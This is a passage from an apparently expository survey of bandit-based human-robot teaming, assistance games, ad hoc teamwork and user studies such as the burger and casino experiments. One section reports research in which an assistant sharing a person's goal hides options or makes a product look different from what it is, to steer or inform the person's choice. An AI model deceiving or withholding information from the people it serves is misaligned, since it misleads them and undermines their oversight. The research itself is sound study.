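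Longer observation can reveal much more. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that when a learner gives up on an arm, the timing shows how far behind the learner believes that arm is. Suppose a learner drops burgers by the interval test of mUCB-Intervals, with the same half-width of √(9.21/n) as before. When the learner drops a burger, the gap is about 2√(9.21/n). An observer sees the learner stop making cheese with tomato after 103 burgers, patty with lettuce after 231 and cheese with lettuce after 922. From these counts, the observer can correctly calculate gaps of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 without seeing any rewards.

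For a UCB learner, who keeps returning to inferior arms, Guo and colleagues use a moment when the learner switches from an inferior arm back to the favourite. The two arms' indices are then almost equal, so the difference between their average rewards must roughly match the difference between their bonuses. The observer can calculate the bonuses from how many times the learner has pulled each arm.

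These estimates have an error of order 1/√n for an arm that the learner has pulled n times, up to a logarithmic factor. This is nearly as good as seeing the rewards, and Guo and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order 1/√n. So a learner who quickly settles on the best arm teaches an observer little about the others. With two arms, halving the observer's error requires a learner with four times the regret. In simulations of this case, the error fell as regret rose, at almost exactly the predicted rate.

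The observer needs to know the learner's algorithm. If only the size of the bonus is unknown, the observer can still tell that one arm is twice as far behind the best as another. But some learners' choices don't show how large the gaps are. For example, a learner might try burgers at random for the first 464 of 10,000 rounds and then always make the one with the best average. Because they settle at a fixed round, their choices show which burger they prefer but not by how much.

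Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner believes instead of the true rewards. They study learners who choose at random with probabilities that depend on their beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. In one of their models, the learner has an estimate μₐ for each arm with uncertainty σₐ, and chooses the arm with probability

qₐ = Φ((μₐ − κ) / σₐ),

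where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. An observer who knows these probabilities can reverse the formula. The uncertainties depend only on how often the learner has pulled each arm, so the observer can calculate them, and κ cancels out when comparing two arms.

This works well only while the learner is undecided. Suppose there are two arms and the learner's uncertainty about each is 0.1. If the learner chooses the first arm with probability 0.69, the believed gap between the arms is about 0.10, and a small error in the probability hardly changes that estimate. A probability of 0.999 implies a gap of 0.62, while 0.9999 implies 0.74. To tell these two probabilities apart, the observer would have to watch thousands of choices during which the learner's beliefs did not change.

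In one experiment, Petriconi and colleagues estimated the probabilities by having the learner update its beliefs only once every 500 to 2,000 rounds. In another, they gave the observer the exact probabilities and considered only rounds in which the arm in question and the learner's eventual favourite each had at least a 0.4 probability of being chosen. The estimates remained usable for Thompson sampling and two other algorithms that do not follow the formula exactly. But people change their minds far more often than once every 500 rounds, so the method would need another way to estimate the probabilities.

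The recovered gaps may also be wrong because the learner may have misjudged the burgers. Unlike a passive observer, the robot in the assistive bandit can help correct this error by making the misjudged burger.

### Assistance games

Assistance games are a broader model of a person and a robot who share a goal that the robot does not know. Unlike the assistive bandit, they usually assume that the person knows the goal from the start. *AssistanceZero* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) both still make this assumption. The robot has to infer the goal from the person's actions, and the person can choose actions that make it clearer. The person in an assistive bandit cannot do this at first because they do not yet know which arm they want.

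*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated assistance game with bandit feedback. In the burger example, each customer has a taste that only the person knows. The person places the patty or the cheese, and the robot sees this and adds a topping. Both then learn whether the customer was satisfied, so the robot sees the reward but not the customer's taste. The person's choice of base affects the burger and also gives the robot information about the customer.

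Like the second mover in sequential play, the robot runs a separate bandit algorithm for each base. Here the algorithms must also adapt to changes, because the person may start to use the bases differently. The person, who can work out what every burger would have earned, plans for both partners and changes the plan as rarely as possible. Regret then grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. If the partners agree beforehand on a code that lets the person communicate a new plan through a series of choices, regret grows only as √T.

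Regret here uses a lower benchmark than before, comparing the team with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would earn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general. This limit matters for large tasks. A computer can compare all 16 joint plans when there are two tastes, two bases and two toppings, but twenty tastes and ten options for each partner give 10³⁰ plans, which is too many to compare.

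*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) considers a person and a robot who each see only part of the situation. It finds that a robot that shares the person's goal would sometimes hide information from that person.

One reason for an assistant to mislead a person is to learn what the person wants. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two computers. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and little about who made its main processor. If neither computer is built for graphics processors, the choice reveals only the minor preference. An assistant that will later have to choose for the person might therefore make one of the computers look as if it were built for them. The assistant gives up some current reward to make the person's choice more informative,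 as the assistive robot does when it makes a burger that nobody requested. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason disappears if the person and the assistant can freely exchange messages.

Another reason is that people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. Suppose one of two options is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. In a common model of human error, the person chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the perceived difference in value. If the assistant reveals the exact values, the person earns an average of 3.86. If it reveals only which option is better, the person expects a difference of 4 and earns an average of 3.93. The gain is small and depends on the assumption that people choose more carefully when they believe more is at stake.

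A third reason arises when the assistant knows something that the person does not. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products. Each had one quality that only the person could see and another that was visible either to the assistant alone or to no one. The assistant could not speak, but it could hide products. When it knew nothing about them, hiding any reduced the average reward. As it knew about more products, the best number to hide rose, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also kept the person from using what they knew about it. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one.

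## When the robot knows the rewards and its partner does not

In the assistive bandit, the person knows more than the robot because only the person sees the rewards, but a robot can also know more than its partner. Suppose the burger shop buys a new robot that already knows every success rate and puts it to work beside an old robot that is still learning them. Nobody can reprogram the old robot, and it cannot understand messages, so the new robot can influence it only by producing results for it to learn from.

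This is an example of ad hoc teamwork, or cooperation without prior coordination. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged researchers to build agents that can work well with unfamiliar teammates in this way.

### Teaching by choice of arm

*To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) models such a team as a bandit. In each round, an informed agent pulls any arm, then a learner pulls any arm except the best one. The team's reward is the sum of what they earn. Both see every choice and every result, but only the informed agent knows the arms' true average rewards and the number of rounds left. It also knows the learner's rule, which is to try every available arm once and then always pull the one with the highest average so far.

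In the burger shop, each robot now makes whole burgers by itself. The old robot cannot handle patties, so it makes either cheese with lettuce (success rate 0.6) or cheese with tomato (0.2). The new robot can also make patty with tomato (0.8).

Suppose the old robot has made cheese with lettuce once and failed, and has made cheese with tomato four times and succeeded once. Left alone, it will never make cheese with lettuce again, just as a greedy person can get stuck. The new robot can make patty with tomato for the highest immediate reward, or it can teach by making cheese with lettuce. If the demonstration succeeds, the average for cheese with lettuce rises to 1/2 and the old robot switches to it.

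With one round left, the expected numbers of successes are:

- without teaching: 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.00
- with teaching: 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.04

Teaching costs 0.2 successes because the new robot makes a worse burger. It has a 60% chance of improving the old robot's next burger by 0.4, for an expected gain of 0.24. In general, with success-or-failure rewards and one round left, teaching is better if a single success would change the learner's choice and

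p* − p₁ < p₁(p₁ − p₂),

where p* is the success rate of the informed agent's best arm, and p₁ and p₂ are those of the learner's better and worse arms.

The first condition depends on the number of trials as well as the averages. If cheese with lettuce had failed four times instead of once, its average would still be zero, but one success would raise it only to 1/5. That is below the 1/4 average of cheese with tomato, so the demonstration would be wasted.

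Teaching also works less well if the learner misses successes, a case that Stone and Kraus do not consider. If the old robot registered only half of them, a demonstration would change its choice with probability 0.3. The expected gain would then fall to 0.12, which is less than the reward given up by demonstrating.

### Planning backwards from the last round

With more rounds left, the new robot must consider how each result will affect later choices. Stone and Kraus solve this with dynamic programming, working backwards from the last round. For every record the learner could have at that point, the program computes the better choice and its expected reward. It then uses these values to find the best choice one round earlier, and so on.

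Suppose two rounds are left in the burger example and the new robot teaches in the first. The last round then depends on what happened:

| Result of the demonstration | Old robot's next burger | Probability | Best last burger for the new robot | Expected successes in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Cheese with lettuce, either result | 0.60 | Patty with tomato | 1.40 |
| Failure | Cheese with tomato succeeds | 0.08 | Patty with tomato | 1.00 |
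| Failure | Cheese with tomato fails | 0.32 | Cheese with lettuce | 1.04 |

In the second row, the old robot's averages are 0 of 2 and 2 of 5, so even a successful demonstration could not change its choice. In the third row, they are 0 of 2 and 1 of 5, so another attempt is worthwhile. The last round yields an average of 1.25 successes, for a total of 1.04 + 1.25 = 2.29. If the new robot waits until the last round to teach, the total is 1.00 + 1.04 = 2.04.

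With two learner arms, the computing time and memory grow at most as R⁵, where R is the number of rounds. In one example with 15 rounds, the program computed the best choice for 81,600 combinations of records and rounds left, and teaching was best in only 1,300 of them.

For normally distributed rewards, Stone and Kraus have an exact solution only for the last round. They tested three simple rules for longer tasks: never teach, teach whenever the learner prefers its worse arm, and teach whenever it would be worthwhile if only one round were left. Each rule did better than the other two in some conditions.

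### When teaching cannot help

Whatever the reward distribution, the informed agent should never pull an arm that the learner is about to pull anyway. Suppose the old robot already prefers cheese with lettuce. Instead of demonstrating it, the new robot can make patty with tomato for two rounds, while the old robot produces the same two results that the single round with the demonstration would have given. The new robot then resumes its original plan one round late. This adds two patty burgers, worth 1.6 successes, and drops the plan's last round, worth at most 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The same reasoning applies when the learner still has an untried arm, because it will try that arm without help.

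The informed agent should also never pull the learner's worst arm. The new robot doesn't need to make cheese with tomato to show the old robot how often that burger fails, because the old robot will make it anyway whenever it overrates the burger.

Having more rounds left usually makes teaching more valuable, but not always. Suppose the old robot has recorded 2 successes in 5 trials of cheese with lettuce and 5 in 12 of cheese with tomato. With one round left, the new robot should teach, which again gives 1.04 expected successes against 1.00 for not teaching. With two rounds left, it should wait, which gives 2.33 expected successes against 2.29 for teaching immediately. The old robot will make cheese with tomato next, and if it fails, as it does 80% of the time, that burger's average drops to 5/13, or 0.38. Cheese with lettuce then has the higher average, 0.40, so the old robot switches to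 it without being taught.

If there are three or more arms and the learner already prefers the best one, demonstrating the second-best arm can be optimal. If a few bad results then put the learner off the best arm, the demonstration makes it less likely to switch to a very poor one.

### Play without a known end

*Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits* (Barrett and Stone, 2011) extends these results to a task that continues forever, with each round's reward worth γ times as much as the previous round's, where γ is below one. This factor can represent the probability that the task continues for another round. The informed agent should still never pull the worst arm or one that the learner is about to pull, and it should not teach while the learner has untried arms.

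They also show that teaching can still be the best choice. In their example, the three arms have average rewards of 10, 9 and 5. The learner has seen one reward of 6 from the second arm and one of 7 from the third, and the second arm gives at least 8 with probability 0.6. At γ = 0.05, teaching is worth at least 16.92 and not teaching at most 16.0.

This example concerns a task that almost always ends after one round. Barrett and Stone's argument compares the worst possible future after teaching with the best after not teaching, so it works only for γ up to about 0.1. Teaching can matter much more in long tasks. In the first burger example, the team gets 1.0 success per round if the new robot never teaches, however long the task lasts. Once the old robot has switched, the team gets 1.4 per round for as long as the old robot keeps making cheese with lettuce. Barrett and Stone do not give an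 algorithm for deciding when to teach in the discounted task.

### Messages that cost something

*Making Friends in the Dark* describes both papers as early work in which the informed agent knows its partner's behaviour and the task beforehand. *Communicating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett, Agmon and colleagues, 2014) drops the assumption that the agent knows its partner's behaviour and lets the agents send messages. A new agent joins a team of n others for R rounds. In each round, the agents can send messages before they all pull arms at the same time. Unlike in the earlier model, every agent can pull every arm.

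The new agent can report its last result, report its average and number of pulls for one arm, or suggest an arm. Each message reduces the team's total reward. Suppose seven old robots are making a burger with a success rate of 0.6 when they could make one with a rate of 0.8. A message that makes all of them switch adds 1.4 successes per round on average. If sending it subtracts 2 successes, the team benefits only if the effect lasts at least two rounds.

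If the agent knows how its teammates choose, it can treat planning as a Markov decision process. The state includes what the team has learned, what the agent has learned, what the agent has told the others, the current round and phase, and the latest suggestion. Barrett and colleagues assume that the teammates pool all their results. Without this assumption, the state would have to include what each teammate knows, and the problem could become exponentially hard.

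If the agent does not know how its teammates choose, its beliefs about their policy become part of the state. Suppose the team has recorded 6 successes in 10 trials of one burger and 1 in 3 of another. A greedy team makes the first burger. A team that uses the paper's version of UCB1 compares

- first burger: 0.60 + √(ln 13 / 10) = 1.11
- second burger: 0.33 + √(ln 13 / 3) = 1.26

and makes the second. If these are the only two possible policies, one choice reveals which the team is using. The agent can therefore be in only three states of belief: both policies are possible, only greedy is, or only UCB1 is. This makes the number of states three times as large. With k deterministic policies, the factor is 2ᵏ − 1.

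The agent can also be unsure about how much its teammates explore. Barrett and colleagues consider a greedy team that chooses at random with unknown probability ε, and a UCB team whose bonus has an unknown multiplier c, with both values between 0 and 1. A UCB team makes the second burger above only if c is greater than about 0.64, which has a prior probability of 36%. An ε-greedy team makes it 25% of the time on average. If an agent initially considered both types equally likely and then sees a teammate make the second burger, it should now give UCB a probability of about 59%.

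Because the agent cannot see the policy directly, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent plans using probabilities for whatever it cannot observe. Planning in such processes can be very hard in general, but here a few numbers describe everything the agent needs to remember about its teammates, so a manageable set of representative beliefs comes close to every belief it could have. Barrett and colleagues use this to prove that the agent can compute a plan as close to optimal as desired in time polynomial in n, R and the inverse of the permitted error. The proof also covers an agent that does not know the arms' success rates, as long as it sees its teammates' choices and their outcomes.

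Exact planning can be impractical even though it takes polynomial time. Even with known teammates and two arms, the bound on the number of states is 6n⁴R¹³, or about 10¹⁷ for seven teammates and ten rounds.

### Teammates outside the model

Barrett and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with an approximate planner that simulates many possible futures and favours the choices that have worked best. Most tests had three arms, ten rounds and seven teammates, with 100 trials per setting. The agent knew the arms' success rates but not its teammates' policy. With ε-greedy and UCB teams, it earned significantly more than either an agent that always pulled the best arm and sent no messages or one that always reported its last result. As the penalty for each message rose, the agent sent fewer messages and its advantage shrank.

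They also tested the agent with teams that students had programmed for a course assignment. These teams followed various rules and did not always share their results, but the agent still planned as if they were ε-greedy or UCB teams that shared everything. At first this made little difference, because the student teams quickly found the best arm without help.

Barrett and colleagues then made the task harder by lowering the best arm's success rate for the teammates during the first five rounds. Neither the team nor the new agent knew about this. The planning agent now generally did better than the two simpler ones, particularly in longer tasks, which left more time to benefit from correcting the team. Messages helped less when there were more arms. The experiment shows that a planner can be useful even with a wrong model of its teammates, but only in a situation designed to mislead them.

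*Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) also prepares agents for unfamiliar partners in longer tasks. When an agent meets a new team, it draws on all the policies it learned in advance instead of selecting just one.

### Separate pulls and joint actions

In all these bandits, the team's reward is the sum of the rewards from separate pulls, so each choice affects the partner only through the information it provides. In the burger matrix, the reward depends on the combination of choices, so a proof that teaching works for separate pulls does not apply.

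*Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies the matrix case separately and calls it leading. The informed agent knows the whole matrix. Its partner chooses the best response to the informed agent's recent choices, so the partner must also know how good its possible responses are. Neither agent has to learn the rewards, so this is a planning problem, not a bandit problem.

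Suppose the person and the robot are stuck at cheese with lettuce, and the person responds only to the robot's last topping. If the robot switches to tomato, the team makes one burger with a success rate of 0.2, and then the person switches to the patty and the rate rises to 0.8. The team loses 0.4 expected successes in the first round and gains 0.2 in each later one, so switching is better if at least four rounds are left. A person who responds to the robot's last ten toppings switches only when more than a quarter of them are tomato. The robot then has to place tomato three times before the person changes, and the team loses 1.2 expected successes in those rounds.

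In larger matrices, the team can lose less reward if the robot leads its partner through intermediate joint actions than if it goes straight to the best one. Stone and colleagues give an algorithm that quickly finds the sequence that loses the least reward if the partner remembers only one choice. With longer memories, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In 30 seconds on a laptop, their program could handle a matrix with 60 actions per agent when the partner remembered one choice, but only four actions per agent when it remembered five.

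## Testing the methods with people

The proof for Partner-Aware UCB applies only when the leader follows UCB, and in simulation the algorithm had linear regret with a leader that chose more like people do. Bıyık and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether the algorithm helps real people. They based some of the experiments' settings on earlier research into how people play bandits alone.

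### How people play alone

In *Cheap but Clever*, Zhang and Yu (2013) analysed the choices of 451 people who each played 20 bandit games. Every game had four arms and 15 trials, and the screen showed all past successes and failures. The knowledge gradient predicted people's choices better than the other rules tested, which included epsilon-greedy and win-stay lose-shift.

Before each trial, this rule gives every arm the score

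(estimated success rate) + (trials left after this one) × (value of the result).

The value of the result is how much one more trial of the arm would raise the highest estimate, on average. Suppose a person starts by treating each arm as if it had succeeded twice and failed twice. After two successes in three trials of one arm, they estimate its rate at 4/7, or 0.571. An untried arm is still at 0.5, but one success would raise its estimate to 0.6, which is 0.029 above the first arm. This happens half the time, so the result is worth about 0.014 for each later trial. The untried arm therefore gets the higher score only if more than five trials remain after this one. Similarly, people became less likely to leave an arm after a failure when the game was nearly over.

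The match was far from exact. People left an arm that had just succeeded more often than the knowledge gradient did, and they explored more than the best possible strategy. Zhang and Yu suggest that participants may have expected the success rates to change. Win-stay, lose-shift predicted participants' choices less well but earned almost the same rewards as they did, so two players with similar scores may choose differently.

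A later experiment also found a lot of exploration, but not in everyone. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played a six-armed bandit for 30 pulls. When playing alone, 21 tried nearly every arm and then settled on one or two. The other 31 kept spreading their choices across the arms to the end. The researchers sorted people into these groups by hand, so the sizes are approximate. Still, the difference suggests that no single model describes all human partners.

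### Choosing the follower's memory length

When Bıyık and colleagues let the follower remember more than the person's last choice (W > 1), they cite Zhang and Yu as evidence that people rely on recent events. The knowledge gradient is weak support for this because its estimates use every past result. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, also by Zhang and Yu, provides better evidence. It found that the knowledge gradient fitted people's choices best when combined with "forgetful" learning, which gives older results less weight.

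A follower does not necessarily need a long window, even when the person is forgetful, because the window contains the person's choices and not their results. The better window length depends on how often the person repeats themselves. With W = 1, the follower predicts correctly whenever the person repeats their last choice. With a very long window, it is right about as often as two of the person's choices picked at random would match. If someone places the patty in 60% of rounds and the cheese in 40%, two random choices match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If this person repeats their previous choice in 70% of rounds, W = 1 is clearly better.

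A designer can measure this in a few pilot sessions by calculating how many of the person's choices each value of W would have predicted. Bıyık and colleagues used W = 2 in their burger experiment and W = 5 in their second experiment, but they did not compare different values of W with people.

### The burger study

In the first experiment, 58 people aged 18 to 69 each made 20 burgers with a naive UCB robot and 20 with a Partner-Aware robot. Half of them started with the naive robot and the rest with the Partner-Aware one. The robot missed half of the satisfied customers, as in the simulations. The first five people worked with a physical robot in the laboratory, and the other 53 took part online because of the pandemic.

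Four success rates are hard to learn from only 20 burgers, so each robot first made 20 burgers with a simulated partner that used naive UCB. The person then took the partner's place. A screen showed how many customers had liked and disliked each kind of burger. The success rates were the same for both robots, but the researchers swapped the actions so that participants would not recognise the task.

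| | Naive UCB | Partner-Aware UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers out of 20 | 12.7 ± 0.6 | 13.5 ± 0.6 |
| Regret, all 58 participants | 3.6 ± 0.31 | 2.7 ± 0.31 |
| Regret, 19 AI researchers | 2.8 ± 0.58 | 1.8 ± 0.47 |
| Regret, 39 other participants | 4.1 ± 0.35 | 3.1 ± 0.39 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant (p < 0.05 for customers and p < 0.005 for regret). Satisfied customers and regret add up to about 16.2 with either robot, which is roughly the number of customers the best burger would have satisfied. The teams therefore satisfied about 83% of that number with the Partner-Aware robot and 78% with the naive one.

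AI researchers had significantly lower regret than other participants with both robots. Being an AI researcher made more difference (1.3) than which algorithm the robot used (1.0). A third of the participants were AI researchers, so the overall averages are better than should be expected from people without that background, such as the staff of a burger shop.

Participants also rated five statements about each robot. With the Partner-Aware robot, they agreed more that they could usually make the burger they wanted, and less that the robot insisted on poor burgers (both p < 0.005). They also agreed less that they would have done better alone (p < 0.05). The difference in how easy the robots were to work with missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p ≈ 0.07), and the difference in how annoying they were only just reached it (p ≈ 0.05). The survey therefore supports the claim about getting the burger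 one wants much better than the claim about ease of working with the robot, although Bıyık and colleagues call it strong support for their method.

The number of satisfied customers depends heavily on luck. At a success rate of 65%, it has a standard deviation of about 2.1 in 20 burgers, so the difference between two sets of 20 has a standard deviation of about 3.0. Averaging over 58 people gives a standard error of 0.4 for the mean difference, half the observed difference of 0.8. If the true difference is 0.8, a repeat of the study would have about an even chance of finding a significant result on this measure. The result for regret is firmer, presumably because regret compares the burgers' true success rates and so leaves out this luck.

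The warm-up may also have favoured the Partner-Aware robot. It warmed up with a naive UCB agent, which is exactly the leader it needs when L = 1. The naive robot also warmed up with a naive agent, and such pairs can deadlock within a few rounds, so some people may have joined a team that was already stuck. The reported regret excludes the warm-up burgers, but the robot's later choices still depended on them.

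### The casino study

In the second, much longer experiment, 24 people aged 18 to 58 each played an online game with 50 casinos, 25 with each algorithm, for 1,000 rounds per casino. Each casino had four slot machines in a two-by-two grid, and the person chose the row while an AI agent chose the column. The person saw every coin they won, and the agent registered 40% of them. As before, a screen kept the counts. Both algorithms played the same 25 casinos, and this time the researchers also matched the individual outcomes, so a given machine in a given round would pay the same with either agent.

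Participants earned an average of 18,825.8 coins with Partner-Aware UCB and 17,717.2 with naive UCB, or about 753 and 709 coins per casino. The advantage of 0.044 coins per round is close to the advantage of 0.04 customers per burger in the first study. Regret was lower with Partner-Aware UCB for 23 of the 24 participants. If the algorithms were equally good, a result at least this favourable to Partner-Aware UCB would occur about once in 670,000 studies. The difference was individually significant for 14 of the 23 participants. Across participants, Partner-Aware UCB had lower regret in 21 of the 25 casinos. The two algorithms were about equal in the other four, which can happen when a casino is so easy that both soon find the best machine or so hard that both do badly.

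The margin of error for earnings was larger with the naive agent (±235.0 coins) than with the Partner-Aware one (±39.3), possibly because some people learned to work around the naive agent's stubbornness and others did not. All five survey statements now favoured Partner-Aware UCB (p < 0.005), but participants on average still thought they could have earned more alone. Bıyık and colleagues find this reasonable, since a person who chose both the row and the column would not have to coordinate with anyone.

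The speed of play limits what this study can show. Participants finished each casino within a minute, or about 17 rounds per second. That is too fast to decide each round separately, so they must have repeated each choice many times in a row. This repetition makes the leader easy for a follower to predict, and it resembles the theorem's assumption that the leader repeats its choices. A person who considers every round separately might be much harder to predict.

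### What the two studies leave untested

In both studies, the screen showed the exact counts for all four options, so participants could compare them much as a UCB agent does. A cook in a real kitchen would have to rely on memory. Participants also never missed a success, so the person was always the right choice for leader. The studies therefore provide no evidence about teams in which the robot sees better or both members miss successes. Only five people shared a room with a physical robot, too few to show whether its movements or delays change how people choose.

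The lack of other baselines is a more serious problem. For example, a robot that always adds tomato would never learn anything, but the person could soon find out which base goes better with tomato. If success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the better of two burgers has an average rate of 2/3. Such a team could satisfy up to 13.3 of 20 customers, almost as many as the 13.5 with the Partner-Aware robot and more than the 12.7 with the naive one. The assumption is plausible because the best of four such burgers would satisfy 16 customers on average, close to the 16.2 in the study.

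By the same calculation, an agent that never changes its column would earn at most 667 coins per casino in the casino study. Partner-Aware UCB earned 753. If the casinos' success rates had a similar distribution, this longer study is much better evidence that the follower's learning is useful.

### When the agent only suggests

In the experiment by Pandya and colleagues, the person and the agent both started without knowing the rewards, as in a team bandit, and both saw every result. But only the person pulled an arm, so the reward did not depend on a joint action and the team could not deadlock. In each round, the person named an arm, saw which one the agent suggested, and then made a final choice.

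People playing alone averaged a regret of 23, the same as UCB on its own. A version of UCB whose bonus shrinks to zero by the last pull had a regret of 22. In teams, though, people averaged 6 points less regret with the modified version than with ordinary UCB. An epsilon-greedy agent that chose at random 10% of the time had a regret of 36 on its own, but people did about as well with it as with UCB. How well an algorithm does alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do with a person.

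People gave up their choice for the agent's suggestion only about once in 30 pulls. Nearly all of the suggestions' influence was on later choices. Without help, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose an arm that the modified UCB would have suggested, but they took fewer than two when they could see its suggestions.

The best partner also depended on the person. Of the people who explored first and then settled, 57% got their best score with the modified UCB, compared with 16% of those who kept exploring. Those who kept exploring more often did best with the epsilon-greedy agent. Pandya and colleagues formed the groups after collecting the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm this pattern.

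### When the AI narrows the choices

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, gave the AI more power by letting it limit people's choices. Their 1,600 participants each played ten games in which they tried to contain a wildfire on a map of 100 tiles. At every step, an AI that had learned the game beforehand scored the burning tiles and blocked any that fell below the best score by more than a set tolerance. The person then chose one of the remaining burning tiles to extinguish. With a tolerance of zero, the AI in effect made the choice, and with the highest tolerance, the person could pick any burning tile.

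An intermediate setting worked best. People's average reward was 29.65% higher than when they chose freely and 2.31% higher than the AI's own. A plausible reason is that the AI ruled out serious mistakes, while the person could still correct it when several tiles had similar scores. The advantage over the AI may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers picked the best of dozens of settings using the same games. They also note that they tested only one simplified game.

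As in a team bandit, the outcome depends on both agents. But the AI moves first and the person sees which options remain, so neither has to predict the other's choice. The AI also does not learn the rewards during play. In the burger shop, the robot would already know the success rates and would put the cheese out of the person's reach.

### When the agent must recognise a new partner

The cooking-game experiment in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) keeps more of the team bandit's assumptions. Two players act at the same time in a shared kitchen, earn a joint score and cannot exchange messages, and the agent does not know how its partner decides. Unlike in the team bandit, the agent has learned in advance how to earn points, and each action changes what the players can do next.

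The agent, called TALENTS, learns several types of partner from recorded games between other agents and practises a response to each. During play, it predicts the partner's next action under each type and gives more weight to the types that predict well. It also returns a small share of the weight to all types after each action, so it can detect when a partner changes strategy.

Suppose there are two types and neither can fall below 1% of the weight. The partner switches from the first type to the second, which now gives each of the partner's actions four times the probability that the first does. The second type has the larger weight after about four actions. Without the minimum weight, if a hundred earlier actions had favoured the first type equally strongly, the change would take about a hundred actions. In simulations where the partner changed halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS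 without the minimum weight did not adapt and earned less reward. The same idea could replace the fixed window in Partner-Aware UCB, so that the algorithm uses a long history when the person is consistent and adapts quickly when they change.

The researchers recruited 119 people, who played for four minutes with each of three agents, one of which was TALENTS. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS as more trustworthy and smoother to work with than one of the other two. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Their reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

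### What ratings measure

People may prefer a partner for reasons other than the team's score. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 116 people play a similar cooking game with three versions of the same agent. Participants could adjust the first version's behaviour, could see but not change the second's settings, and had no information about the third's. Unlike in a team bandit, people could give the first version instructions before each round, and neither they nor the agent had to learn the rewards from scratch.

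When scores were equal, people rated the adjustable agent 1.55 points more effective on a 21-point scale than the one with hidden settings. Each extra dish the team delivered raised the rating by 1.25 points, so being in control raised it about as much as 1.2 extra dishes. In several kitchens, people also chose settings that made the agent more predictable, even though other settings would have scored at least as well.

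This offers another explanation for the survey results in the burger study. The naive robot often prevented people from making the burger they wanted, so they may have disliked it because they lost control as well as because customers were unsatisfied. Ratings are still useful, since people may refuse to work with a robot they dislike, but ratings cannot replace a measure of performance.

### A test procedure

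A designer who wants to test a robot for a task like the burger shop should start by choosing what to compare it with. Each baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Naive UCB | Does it help to predict the person? |
| A robot that always adds the same topping | Does it help to have a robot that adapts? |
| A Partner-Aware follower without an exploration bonus | Does the robot need to explore? |
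| A Partner-Aware follower with another W | Does the length of its memory matter? |
| The person choosing both layers | Is a team better than a person alone? |

One person cannot test all of these without getting tired, so the designer should pick one main comparison in advance and use separate groups for the others.

All robots should start with the same records. Instead of warming up each robot with a simulated partner, the designer can use a fixed warm-up, such as five burgers of each kind, and show the same results to every robot and participant. This prevents a robot from starting in a deadlock that it formed with another partner.

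The later results should match too. The simplest way is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each round, use the same numbers for every robot, and count a burger as a success if the number is below its success rate. Two teams that make the same burger in the same round then get the same result. If one team makes a burger with a success rate of 0.8 and the other makes one with a rate of 0.6, their results differ in 20% of rounds, compared with 44% if the draws are independent, so luck affects the comparison much less. Swapping the action labels between sessions, as in the burger study, keeps participants from recognising the task.

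People improve with practice, so equal numbers of participants should start with each robot. Three robots can be ordered in six ways, so the number of participants should be a multiple of six. Comparing the first sessions alone is also useful, because one robot may teach people habits that they carry over to the next.

Longer sessions reduce the number of people needed. With independent draws and 20 burgers per robot, a study would need about 110 people for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.04 customers per burger. With 80 burgers per robot, it would need about 28. Both figures assume that differences between people's results come only from chance, so a real study needs more people. The participants should know how many rounds there are, since this affects how much they explore, and the program should require a new decision in each round so that nobody can hold down a key. With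 a physical robot, the person should commit to a choice before the arm moves. Otherwise they can see what the robot chooses before deciding.

The main measure should be regret calculated from the true success rates, expressed in satisfied customers. The designer should also decide in advance which survey statement matters most. If there is no real difference between the robots and the five statements are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 0.05 level. Comparing ratings at equal scores, as McDonald and Gonzalez did, helps separate how people feel about a robot from how well the team performed.

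Some groups should play without counts on the screen, and others should not see every success. Both conditions are closer to a real kitchen, and the second also tests what happens when the person is no longer the better observer.

To detect deadlocks, the designer has to know which burger each agent is aiming for. The program can ask the person in a random fifth of rounds, before they see the robot's choice. Pandya and colleagues asked for a first choice in every round, but doing so here might encourage people to stick to their plans. The program should also record a Partner-Aware robot's predictions. These can be wrong for a round or two after the person switches, even when there is no deadlock. The designer should report how many teams end in a deadlock as well as the average regret.
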